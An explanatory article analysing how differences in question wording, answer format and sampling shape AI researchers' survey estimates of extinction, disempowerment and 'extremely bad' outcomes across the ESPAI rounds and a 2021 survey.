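# How question wording affects AI researchers' estimates of extinction, disempowerment and a drastically worse future

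## Who was asked, and what did each question say?

Since 2016, several surveys have asked researchers who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) for the probability that the technology will bring disaster on humanity. The surveys described the disaster in different words, so "the chance of extinction from AI" is not an accurate summary of all the answers, which newspapers and magazines have quoted widely. One question concerned an outcome that is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", another concerned extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, and a third concerned a future worth "drastically less than it could have been". Because these are different events, a researcher could consistently give a different probability for each. People also sometimes change their answer when a question is presented differently but its content stays the same, which psychologists call a framing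 effect.

Existential catastrophe, the widest term in this area, means that intelligent life from Earth either dies out or suffers a drastic loss of its potential that it can never make good. Humanity could survive and still lose most of its potential, for example through disempowerment, in which humans lose their say over the future. None of the survey questions used the term. Each covered part of its meaning, and some also covered outcomes outside it.

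### The surveys

Most of the figures come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has run with various collaborators. It goes to people who have recently published at leading AI venues, mostly conferences. Katja Grace and John Salvatier ran the first round with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans (AI Impacts, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2016). Grace, Salvatier and colleagues reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) that they contacted 1,634 authors from the 2015 meetings of two machine learning conferences, NIPS and ICML, and that 352 (21%) responded.

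For the second round, six years later, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at the same two conferences in 2021 (NIPS had by then become NeurIPS). It received 738 responses, some of them partial, a response rate of 17% (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). For the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues widened the pool to six venues and offered each participant $50 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They reached 18,459 working email addresses and heard back from 2,778 people, or 15%. AI Impacts also ran a round in 2024 and promised the results "soon" in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

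Response rates like these could bias the results if people with strong views are keener to take part. The ESPAI team tried to limit this by keeping the invitation vague. In 2023 it gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Grace and colleagues also compared samples of respondents and non-respondents using public information. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. This check covers only traits that can be looked up, such as employer and citation count, so it cannot directly show whether worried researchers answered more often than unworried ones.

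The 2021 survey was much smaller. A staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. They included the institute's own research team, people who had recently left OpenAI, and researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and the funder Open Philanthropy. Forty-four replied, or about 38%. The total of 117 is approximate because some of the contacts who passed the survey on had to estimate how many colleagues fitted the description. Some recipients did technical safety research, and others worked on strategy or governance. Very few ESPAI respondents, by contrast, had worked on AI risk before they were surveyed.

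### The wordings

The oldest of the ESPAI's questions on disaster uses the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey told respondents to set aside tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Grace and colleagues started from the definition in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and deliberately made it more demanding. The earlier definition required only that a machine manage "most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

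Respondents to the five-outcome question assume that HLMI will exist at some point and judge its overall effect on humanity "in the long run". They divide 100% among five outcomes, which are extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad. Only the two extremes have examples, "rapid growth in human flourishing" and "human extinction". The text in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* matches the later questionnaires word for word, so rewording cannot explain any change in the answers between rounds.

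Because "extremely bad" is vague, the team added two questions in 2022 to find out what respondents meant by it. Both named extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) added a version limited to the next 100 years. The two questions in the 2021 survey described the outcome in terms of the future's value and came with explanatory notes.

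| Question | Survey | Decisive phrase | Cause named | HLMI assumed? | Time limit | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-outcome question | ESPAI 2016, 2022, 2023 | "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | HLMI | Yes | None ("in the long run") | Five shares adding to 100% |
| Extinction-or-disempowerment question | ESPAI 2022, 2023 | "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Future AI advances | No | None | One free percentage |
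| Loss-of-control version | ESPAI 2022, 2023 | Same phrase | Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | No | None | One free percentage |
| Hundred-year version | ESPAI 2023 | Same phrase | Future AI advances | No | Next 100 years | One free percentage |
| Value-loss question on research | 2021 survey | "drastically less than it could have been" | Too little technical AI safety research | No | None | One free probability |
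| Value-loss question on intentions | 2021 survey | Same phrase | AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended | No | None | One free probability |

The column on HLMI matters more than it may seem to. Someone who assumes HLMI gives a conditional probability, while someone who answers the extinction-or-disempowerment question has to allow for the possibility that HLMI never arrives. If both questions meant exactly the same disaster, the two answers would be related like this:

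P(disaster) = P(disaster | HLMI) × P(HLMI) + P(disaster | no HLMI) × P(no HLMI)

A researcher might think there is an 80% chance that HLMI will ever exist, a 10% chance of disaster if it does, and a 1% chance of disaster from weaker AI if it doesn't. That researcher should answer 10% to a question that assumes HLMI will exist and 8.2% (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1%) to one that doesn't. The gap shrinks as confidence that HLMI will exist grows, and disappears at 100%.

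The answer format differs too. In AI Impacts' questionnaire, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the five outcome boxes start at zero above a running total, so every point given to "extremely bad" has to come from another outcome. The extinction questions have a single blank, so respondents don't have to divide points among outcomes.

### What a median of 5% means

Survey reports usually summarise the answers with a median, a mean or both. The median is the middle answer once all the answers stand in order, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. For estimates of disaster the two can behave very differently. Suppose nine researchers give these (invented) chances of an extremely bad outcome:

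0, 0, 1, 2, **5**, 6, 8, 10, 13

The median is 5% and the mean is also 5%. A year later the four most worried researchers have become more worried, and the others have not moved:

0, 0, 1, 2, **5**, 10, 20, 22, 30

The median is still 5%, because the fifth person in line has not changed their answer, but the mean has doubled to 10%. The median can therefore stay the same even when people far from the middle change their answers a lot, while a few very high answers can raise the mean.

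A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents answered 5% or more and at least half answered 5% or less. It does not mean that 5% of researchers expect disaster. In the first set of answers, nobody expects it, since the highest of the nine estimates is 13%. If 5 researchers in 100 were certain of disaster and the other 95 ruled it out, the median would be zero.

Medians can also jump when only a few answers change, because people tend to answer in round numbers. If 50 of 99 respondents write 5% and the other 49 write 10%, the median is 5%. If one person then switches from 5% to 10%, the median doubles to 10%. Each person's shares for the five outcomes add up to 100%, so the mean shares do too, but the medians may not.

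### Who answered which question

In 2023 every participant received the five-outcome question, and near the end of the survey each received one of the three extinction questions, which the software picked at random. AI Impacts reports that 97% of respondents answered the five-outcome question and 95% answered one of the extinction questions. For the five-outcome question, 2,704 people divided 100% among the outcomes. Because each participant received only one extinction question, those answers were split among the three versions, with 1,321 for extinction or disempowerment, 661 for the loss-of-control version and 655 for the hundred-year version.

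Fewer people answered in the 2022 round. The five-outcome question received 559 answers, and only some participants were given an extinction question. Of these, 149 answered the general wording and 162 answered the loss-of-control version. The 2016 round did not include the extinction questions.

Nearly everyone in the 2023 survey answered both the "extremely bad" question and a question about extinction, so comparing the two sets of answers largely removes differences in who took part. A strict comparison would pair each person's two answers, which the published anonymised data make possible. However, the questions also differ in how they describe the disaster, what they assume about HLMI and the format of the answer. Their order was also fixed. Respondents gave a number for "extremely bad" before they reached the extinction question, and in the 2022 questionnaire the extinction question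 came after two blocks about AI safety, one of them built around a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

The extinction questions went to different people, but each person's wording was assigned at random, so the groups should differ only by chance. The typical chance error in a mean falls with the square root of the number of answers, so it is about half as large among 661 people as among 162, if opinions are equally spread out. These questions differ only in a phrase or a time limit, so comparing them is the cleanest test of wording in the set.

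Comparisons across surveys have neither safeguard. The 2023 survey came a year after the 2022 one and drew its pool from six venues instead of two. Grace and colleagues checked whether the larger pool mattered, and found that the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held views very similar to those of the full sample. No similar check is possible between the ESPAI and the 2021 survey, because their respondents, invitations and questions all differ. The 2021 survey put both of its questions to the same 44 people, so its two answers can be compared with each other.

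### Which events contain which

Some of these questions stand in a strict logical order. If humanity dies out because it could not control advanced AI systems, then AI advances caused its extinction. The reverse does not hold: a group could keep full control of an AI system and use it to engineer a deadly virus. So the event in the loss-of-control version lies inside the event in the extinction-or-disempowerment question. The hundred-year version lies inside it as well, because anything that happens in the next 100 years happens at some time. An event can never be more probable than a wider event that contains it:

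P(loss of control causes it) ≤ P(AI advances cause it)

P(AI advances cause it within 100 years) ≤ P(AI advances cause it ever)

The loss-of-control event can be at most as probable as the general one. AI Impacts calls it "necessarily less probable", which is slightly too strong, because a researcher who thinks loss of control is the only route to such a disaster can consistently give both the same number. Either the loss-of-control version or the hundred-year version could be more probable, because each covers cases the other excludes. For example, a disaster caused by loss of control 300 years from now counts only in the loss-of-control version, while a plague in 2060 designed by an AI still firmly under its makers' control counts only in the hundred-year version.

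These inequalities hold for any one person whose estimates are consistent. If everyone in a population were consistent, the population's median and mean for the narrower event could not exceed those for the wider one. But different people answered each version, so a random sample could still give a higher median or mean for the narrower event by chance.

The five-outcome question does not fit into this order, because a consistent person's answer to it could be higher or lower than their answer on extinction. Its "e.g." allows for calamities other than extinction or disempowerment, which could raise the answer. But the question covers only the effects of HLMI, which could lower it, since a weaker AI system might conceivably do the damage first.

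The value-loss questions also combine a broad outcome with a narrow set of causes. Extinction would normally count as a drastic loss of value, and so would many futures in which people survive. But the loss must result from AI failing to do what the people deploying it intended, which excludes the engineered virus because the AI did what they intended.

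## How have researchers answered the "extremely bad" question since 2016?

The median answer for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while the mean rose from 9% to 14% and then fell back to 9%. In 2019, a team that included two members of the first ESPAI team asked researchers almost the same question. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported a median of 2% from that survey.

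| Survey | Median, "extremely bad" | Mean, "extremely bad" | Gave it 10% or more | Gave it 50% or more | Median, "extremely good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 5% | 9% | – | 3% | 20% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2% | 7% | – | – | 20% |
| ESPAI 2022 | 5% | 14% | 48% | 9% | 10% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 5% | 9% | 38% | – | 10% |

### What changed between 2016 and 2022

Of the 559 people who answered in 2022, 48% gave "extremely bad" at least a 10% chance. If about a dozen more had done so, the median would have been 10% instead of 5%. AI Impacts found that a quarter of respondents answered 0%. The remaining 27% gave a figure above zero but below 10%, so the 5% median fairly describes the answers of little more than a quarter of the researchers.

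The means show how opinion moved across all five outcomes:

| Outcome | Mean, 2016 | Mean, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 27% | 24% |
| On balance good | 30% | 26% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 18% |
| On balance bad | 14% | 17% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 14% |

(The 2022 figures add to 99% because of rounding.) The figures for both bad outcomes rose, and those for the other three fell. The combined figure for the bad outcomes rose from 23% to 31%, and the worst outcome accounted for five of those eight percentage points.

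Much of the rise in the mean probably came from a small group of very worried people. According to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), the share of respondents who gave "extremely bad" a chance of 50% or more rose from 3% to 9%. Their answers contributed at least 4.5 points (9% × 50%) to the 2022 mean of 14%. If this group gave 65% on average in both years, its growth would account for 3.9 points (6% × 65%) of the mean's 5-point rise, but could not move the median.

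The "extremely good" answers showed the opposite pattern. The median halved, from 20% to 10%, but the mean fell only from 27% to 24%, so many researchers must still have given this outcome a high probability. Because a median can fall that far without many people changing their minds, the medians for the two outcomes are poor evidence that optimism halved while pessimism stayed the same.

### Why did the 2019 survey get 2%?

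Zhang and colleagues wrote to 2,652 authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and 524 (20%) responded. They also contacted the 352 people who had taken the 2016 survey, and 84 replied. Across the two groups, 373 people answered the five-outcome question. Their median estimates were 20% for extremely good, 27% for on balance good, 16% for neutral, 10% for on balance bad and 2% for extremely bad.

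AI Impacts called this a "similar but non-identical question" when it compared the 2% with its own 5%. The two questions differ mainly in how they define HLMI. In the 2019 survey, it meant human-level machine intelligence, which exists when machines can collectively perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The ESPAI definition requires machines to perform every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Machines could meet the 2019 standard and fall well short of the ESPAI's, so a researcher who thinks that danger grows with capability could reasonably give a lower probability in the 2019 survey.

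The survey contained a partial test of this explanation. The people recontacted from 2016 saw the old definition and everyone else saw the new one, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups. But they compared a single score for each respondent, which combines all five probabilities:

score = 2 × P(extremely good) + P(on balance good) − P(on balance bad) − 2 × P(extremely bad)

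The score runs from −2 to 2. Moving three percentage points of probability from "extremely bad" to "on balance bad" raises it by only 0.03, so a gap like the one between 5% and 2% could easily go unnoticed. The recontacted group was also small, and its members had all chosen to take part twice. The test is therefore only weak evidence against the definition as the explanation.

Differences between the samples are a less likely cause, because both surveys drew on the same two conferences and had almost equal response rates (21% and 20%).

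Researchers may have been slightly more optimistic in 2019 than in 2016. The average score was 0.52 in 2016 and 0.59 in 2019, but Zhang and colleagues found that the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The same formula applied to the 2022 means gives 0.29, so on this measure the large change came after 2019. The median for "extremely good" is consistent with that timing, since it was still 20% in 2019.

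The means also differ less than the medians, at 9% in 2016 and 7% in 2019. If the share of people answering 5% or more slips from just over half to just under half, the median drops to the next lower answer, which could easily be 2%. The difference was probably modest, and the median magnified it. We can't tell from the published results how much of it came from the new definition, because for most respondents the definition and the survey year changed together. A separate median for the recontacted people would help, but Zhang and colleagues pooled the two groups in all their analyses of this question. In their appendix they also describe the 2% as the chance that HLMI "could lead to human extinction", which is narrower than the option their respondents read.

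### Why did the answers fall between 2022 and 2023?

The share of respondents who gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38% in a little over a year. With 559 answers in one round and 2,704 in the other, the drop is more than four times its standard error of about 2.3 percentage points.

The mean for "extremely good" fell too, so the drop does not simply reflect growing optimism. Grace and colleagues describe a slight shift away from both extremes. In 2023, 64% of respondents still gave each extreme a chance above zero. Although 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly half of that group put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

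One obvious possible explanation is the addition of four venues. Grace and colleagues found similar opinions at the old and new venues, but their table compares predicted dates and does not include the "extremely bad" question. The two groups differed by about three months on when HLMI would have a 50% chance of being feasible, and by less than a year on all but three of the milestones.

A rough calculation helps here. About 58% of the 2023 participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Suppose that such authors had not changed their views since 2022 and still gave a mean of 14%. To bring the overall mean down to 9%, the other 42% would have needed a mean of about 2%:

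0.58 × 14% + 0.42 × 2% ≈ 9%

The two groups agree closely about dates, so it would be strange if their estimates of the chance of disaster differed sevenfold. The new venues may have contributed to the drop, but the NeurIPS and ICML authors probably also gave lower answers in 2023.

Drop-out was also higher in 2022, when only 73% of respondents finished the survey, compared with 95% in 2023. In 2022, 559 of the 738 participants answered the five-outcome question, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. If less worried people were more likely to drop out in 2022, that year's results were too pessimistic. Even if all 179 missing people would have answered 0%, the 2022 mean would have been 10.6% (14% × 559 ÷ 738), still above the 2023 mean of 9%. The share giving at least 10% would have been 36%, slightly below the 2023 figure. Drop-out could therefore explain part of the fall, but it could explain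 nearly all of it only under an absurd assumption like this one. Payment may have helped keep people to the end, since everyone in 2023 could earn $50, whereas in 2022 AI Impacts experimented with the reward before settling on that amount.

Estimates of disaster fell between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, despite events that might have been expected to raise them. OpenAI launched ChatGPT, two open letters about AI safety drew wide publicity, and governments began to discuss regulation. Researchers also moved the date by which they saw a 50% chance of HLMI from 2060 to 2047. Daily use of chatbots may have made catastrophe seem less plausible, or the attention from governments may have been reassuring, but these are guesses, since the survey did not ask people why their views had changed. The 2022 round may also have been the unusual one, as the mean in 2023 was the same as in 2016.

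### How firm is the 5% of 2023?

The median probability given to "extremely bad" barely varies between groups of respondents. Grace and colleagues report a median of 5% for people in industry and for those in academia, and also for those who took their first degree in Asia and those who took it in North America. The medians for "extremely good" differed more, at 15% for the Asian group and 10% for the North American group. Seniority also made little difference to the "extremely bad" answers. Overall, 58% of respondents gave that outcome a probability of at least 5%, as did 59% of those with more than 1,000 citations and 56% of those with more than 10,000. The share was lower, at 48%, among people who had spent 20 years or more in their current field, which puts that group's median below 5%.

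A larger possible source of bias is the 492 people who opened the 2023 survey but didn't answer anything. If all of them would have given "extremely bad" less than 5%, including them would lower the share at 5% or more from 58% to 49% and put the median just under 5%. AI Impacts considers this bias small, because people could see only three pages of questions before they had to answer something, and only the third page mentioned extinction. Many of the 492 had probably left before reaching it.

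### The 2024 round

The results of the 2024 survey still seem to be unpublished, so the latest published answers to the "extremely bad" question date from October 2023. When AlexChalk (2025) asked for more recent figures on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied in July 2025 that they should be out soon. The FAQ from AI Impacts, written after the paper on the 2023 survey came out in a journal in October 2025, still lists them as forthcoming and includes no 2024 figure for the question. According to the FAQ, the 2024 team gave people who declined to take part a link where they could explain why. Only 12 of the tens of thousands of non-respondents gave a reason, and two of those 12 wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

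More recent surveys of researchers have asked different questions. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the respondents to one survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That result can't extend the series of "extremely bad" estimates, because a researcher who puts the chance of disaster at 2% might support a slowdown even if one who puts it at 20% opposes it.

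## Did naming extinction or disempowerment change the answers?

A researcher who gives an "extremely bad" outcome a 5% chance may be thinking of extinction, a war that kills a billion people, or both. AI Impacts added the extinction-or-disempowerment question in 2022 to find out which. If researchers had given much lower answers to it than to "extremely bad", they must have been counting much besides extinction as "extremely bad".

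Researchers did not give lower estimates when the question named extinction or disempowerment. Grace and colleagues report a median of 5% for this question in both 2022 and 2023, with a mean of 15.7% from 149 people in 2022 and 16.2% from 1,321 people in 2023.

| Outcome | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave it 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
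| Extinction or disempowerment | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | – |
| "Extremely bad" | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |

In 2022 the two means were 1.7 percentage points apart. That gap could easily be chance, because the mean for extinction or disempowerment came from only 149 answers and has a standard error of about 1.8 points. In 2023 the standard error was only about 0.6 points, so the gap of 7.2 points was too large to be chance.

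### Where the 2023 answers differed

Both medians were 5%, but a small change in the answers would have doubled one of them. In 2023, 47% of respondents put the probability of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. If about 40 more of the 1,321 had answered 10% instead of 5%, the median would have been 10%.

Most of the gap between the means comes from the high answers. If people who answered below 10% averaged 2% on both questions, those who answered 10% or more must have averaged about 20% for "extremely bad" and about 32% for extinction or disempowerment. The spread of the answers fits this. The middle half of the extinction-or-disempowerment answers spanned 19 percentage points, so the top quarter were all 19% or higher. For "extremely bad", Grace and colleagues found that only one person in ten gave 25% or more.

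Some groups also gave different medians on the two questions. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 5% for "extremely bad" and 10% for extinction or disempowerment, while those who took theirs in North America gave 5% for both. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave medians of 5% and 9%, while those who had thought little about it gave 5% for both. Grace and colleagues don't say whether the groups' extinction medians come from the general question alone or from all three versions pooled. Pooling could have raised them, because the loss-of-control version drew higher answers.

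The answers to the two questions also changed differently between 2022 and 2023. The mean for "extremely bad" fell by five points, while the mean for extinction or disempowerment rose by half a point. That rise is nearly three standard errors away from a five-point fall, so the drop in the "extremely bad" answers is weak evidence that researchers came to see extinction as less likely.

### Did "extremely bad" mean extinction?

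In March 2023 AI Impacts guessed from the medians of its two new questions, 5% and 10%, that "a lot of the extremely bad bucket" referred to disasters on the scale of extinction. In 2025, using the larger survey, Grace and colleagues similarly wrote that the closeness of the answers "might suggest" that extinction or similar disempowerment made up most of the extremely bad outcomes people imagined.

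Equal medians can't show this, because they say nothing about whether people had the same outcomes in mind. Here are five invented researchers, none of whom gives extinction or disempowerment a higher chance than "extremely bad":

| Researcher | A | B | C | D | E | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" | 0% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 5% | 7.4% |
| Extinction or disempowerment | 0% | 0% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 3% |

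Both medians are 5%, but extinction and disempowerment account for only about 40% of the probability that these five people put on "extremely bad" (3 ÷ 7.4). They put the rest on milder disasters, and most of it comes from D and E.

The means are better evidence than the medians that AI Impacts cited, provided that nobody gives extinction or disempowerment a higher probability than an "extremely bad" outcome. In that case, no higher answers can offset lower ones, so the two means can be equal only if everyone gives the same probability for both. The 2022 means were close to equal. Even if chance had inflated the extinction-or-disempowerment mean by two standard errors, the true figure would be about 12%, more than four-fifths of the 14% for "extremely bad". The guess was therefore reasonable on the 2022 results alone.

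In 2023, the mean for extinction or disempowerment was 16.2%, compared with 9% for "extremely bad", so many people must have given the supposedly narrower outcome the higher number. Some may have done the same in 2022. The close match that year could then be due to two effects cancelling out, with milder disasters raising the "extremely bad" answers and something else raising the extinction-or-disempowerment answers by a similar amount.

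In both years, at least half of the researchers who received the extinction-or-disempowerment question answered 5% or more. This finding doesn't depend on what "extremely bad" meant.

### What a consistent researcher would answer

A consistent researcher should usually give extinction or disempowerment the lower figure, since "extremely bad" also covers other calamities and its question assumes HLMI.

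A researcher whose answers matched the 2023 means would give 9% for "extremely bad" and 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment. If this researcher considers any extinction or disempowerment extremely bad and is 80% sure that HLMI will exist, disasters caused by HLMI can contribute at most 7.2 points (0.8 × 9%) to the 16.2%. The remaining 9 points must come from other sources.

The 9 points could come from AI that falls short of HLMI, for instance if it helped someone design a virus that killed everybody, so that HLMI never arrived. If all 9 points came from futures without HLMI, which have a probability of 20%, the researcher would have to think weaker AI destroys or disempowers humanity in 45% of them (9 ÷ 20). Someone more than about 92% sure of HLMI could not reach 16.2% in this way, even if every future without it ended in disaster. A weaker AI could also disempower humanity for good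 before HLMI arrived, and this too would be missing from an answer about the effects of HLMI.

Researchers do worry about weaker systems. In the 2023 survey, 73% of those who rated a list of scenarios said that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years. But Grace and colleagues point out that people may rate a scenario highly because it seems likely or because it would be terrible, so the ratings can't be turned into probabilities. To explain the whole gap, weaker AI would have to account for more than half of the total risk in the average answer. Some researchers may believe that, but it would be a surprising view for the field as a whole.

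Respondents may also disagree about how bad disempowerment is. Someone who imagines humans living comfortably under the rule of machines might rate that future "on balance bad" in the five-outcome question and still count it as permanent and severe disempowerment. Respondents gave "on balance bad" a mean probability of 18% in 2023, which could include a substantial chance of such futures. The word "similarly" should discourage this reading, because it limits the question to disempowerment as severe as extinction, but each respondent has to decide what is that severe.

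### One blank against five boxes

The answers could also differ even when the underlying beliefs are identical. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, showed that when people assign probabilities to a list of possible events, their answers are biased towards giving each event the same probability. They attribute this to people starting with equal probabilities and then adjusting too little for what they know. The probabilities people give therefore depend on how many events are listed, an effect called partition dependence.

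The five-outcome question divides the future into five, so an equal share is 20%. The extinction-or-disempowerment question has one blank, which implies two possibilities (the disaster happens or it doesn't), so an equal share is 50%. If a researcher believes the chance of disaster is 5%, their answer would drift up towards the equal share on both questions, but further on the one with a single blank.

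Psychologists have produced the effect with changes of wording alone. People tend to give a higher figure for the chance that Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week than for the chance that the hottest day will be Sunday. The event is the same, but the first wording suggests two possibilities and the other suggests seven. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated this and several other experiments from 2003 with 603 Americans:

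| What people estimated | Mean, wording that suggests two possibilities | Mean, wording that suggests more | Equal share under the second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 32% | 27% | 14% |
| The hottest day is a weekday | 57% | 67% | 71% |
| A certain applicant gets a job offer | 60% | 48% | 10% |
| A certain share rises most out of 30 | 20% | 18% | 3% |

Five of the seven days are weekdays, so for the weekday question the equal share is higher when people think of seven days (71%) than when they think of two possibilities (50%). People's answers were also higher with the seven-day wording, which shows that the wording with two possibilities doesn't simply make people write bigger numbers. However, the effects were mostly smaller than in the original experiments, and Ding and Feldman found no reliable difference for the share price. That is the least encouraging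 result for applying the idea to the ESPAI, because the share price question drew the lowest estimates of the four, with medians of 10% and 5%.

AI researchers may also show this bias. Fox and Clemen found that it shrinks as people know more about the subject, but that leading experts in decision analysis, whose field includes assessing probabilities, still showed it. AI researchers know a great deal about AI, but nobody has any experience of how often HLMI leads to disaster. Question format also affects their answers elsewhere in the same survey. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked half of the participants who were asked about HLMI how many years it would take to have a given chance of being feasible, such as 50%. They asked the other half how likely it was to be feasible by certain dates. The combined forecast reached 50% in 17 years for the first group and 34 years for the second.

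#### Could it explain the whole gap?

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* treats a judged probability as a mixture of a person's support for an event and a prior belief that all the listed events are equally likely. In its simplest form, with w as the weight on equal shares, that gives:

answer = (1 − w) × belief + w × (1 ÷ number of possibilities)

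With a belief of 5% and a weight of 10%, the answer is 6.5% with five boxes and 9.5% with one blank. Reproducing the 2023 means of 9% and 16.2% would require a weight of 24% and an average belief of about 5.5% for both outcomes. If this account is right, both means overstate what researchers believe.

Not everyone can have done this, because with a weight of 24% even a person who thought disaster impossible would answer 12% in the single blank (0.24 × 50%), and at least half of the respondents wrote 5% or less. The drift would have to come from a minority, perhaps people who had no idea and so wrote 50% in the single blank and 20% for "extremely bad". About 24% of respondents would have to guess this way to produce a gap of 7.2 points. But the spread of the answers implies that no more than about a quarter of respondents put extinction or disempowerment above 24%. Nearly all of them would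 have to be guessing, so hardly anyone could have given a high estimate and meant it. Partition dependence may therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

The 2022 survey used the same five boxes and the same single blank, but its means differed by only 1.7 points. A bias from the answer format should have been about as strong in both years, so either something else changed or chance hid a larger gap among the 149 people who answered in 2022.

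Question order is one possible explanation, because AI Impacts changed the order and flow of the questions in 2023 and added new ones. About half of the participants rated worrying scenarios, such as a powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were wrong. If these scenarios came before the extinction-or-disempowerment question, they could have raised the answers to it. The survey software assigned topics at random, so anyone with the data could check whether participants who rated the scenarios gave higher estimates.

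The ESPAI did not test partition dependence on either question. Everyone used five boxes to answer the question that included "extremely bad" and one blank to answer the question about extinction or disempowerment, so the outcome and the format always changed together. A direct test would ask a random half of the respondents for the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome as a single percentage. If their answers were well above those of the people with five boxes, the format would be responsible, because both groups would be estimating the same outcome.

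### Two answers from the same person

Respondents had already given a figure for "extremely bad" when they reached the extinction-or-disempowerment question, so the earlier answer may have influenced the later one. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, call this carryover. They model an expert's answer in an online survey as a mixture of the expert's belief, a pull toward equal shares and a pull toward previous answers. Their model deals with estimates of continuous quantities, so it applies to the ESPAI only by analogy. If carryover did occur, it would have drawn the two figures together, making similar answers even weaker evidence that people had the same outcomes in mind. The gap in 2023 would then have appeared despite carryover.

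Grace and colleagues compare the two questions only through group figures and do not report how individuals' two answers relate. But the published percentages do set a minimum. If 47% of researchers put extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more and only 38% did so for "extremely bad", then at least 9% must have given extinction or disempowerment the higher chance. The true share could be much larger, because this minimum leaves out anyone whose answers were both above 10%, such as 15% for "extremely bad" and 40% for extinction or disempowerment.

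Pairing each person's answers in the public data would help separate the explanations. If many people gave extinction or disempowerment a much lower figure than "extremely bad", milder disasters would make up a substantial part of the "extremely bad" answers. A cluster of people who answered 20% for "extremely bad" and 50% for extinction or disempowerment would suggest partition dependence. Fear of weaker AI would be harder to detect, since it would raise the figure for extinction or disempowerment, but not to any particular number.

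## Why did a narrower question about losing control get a higher answer?

Loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so a consistent researcher can't give it a higher probability than AI advances in general. Yet the median answer to the loss-of-control question was 10% in both 2022 and 2023, compared with 5% for the general question. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) described the higher figure as "weirdly more" than the general one.

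Both questions describe the outcome in the same words, and only the cause differs. Grace's post, however, called the outcome "x-risk" (existential risk) in one question and "human extinction" in the other. One reader commented that the two medians had not seemed surprising at first, because x-risk is the broader term.

| Version | Year | Answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | Width of the middle half | Gave it 10% or more |
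|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 22.1 | 5% | 19 points | – |
| Loss of control | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 26.2 | 10% | 29 points | – |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23 | 5% | 19 points | 47% |
| Loss of control | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 26 | 10% | 29 points | 51% |
| Hundred-year | 2023 | 655 | 14.4% | 22.2 | 5% | 19.9 points | 41% |

### Could the gap be chance?

By chance, more of the worried researchers could have received the loss-of-control version, as AI Impacts suggested in 2022. The standard deviations that Grace and colleagues published, which measure how widely the answers vary, make it possible to check. The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers. For 2022 this gives:

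General question: 22.1 ÷ √149 = 1.81 points

Loss-of-control version: 26.2 ÷ √162 = 2.06 points

Difference between the two means: √(1.81² + 2.06²) = 2.74 points

The means were 4.8 points apart, or 1.75 standard errors. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would turn up about one time in 12, so chance was a reasonable explanation in 2022.

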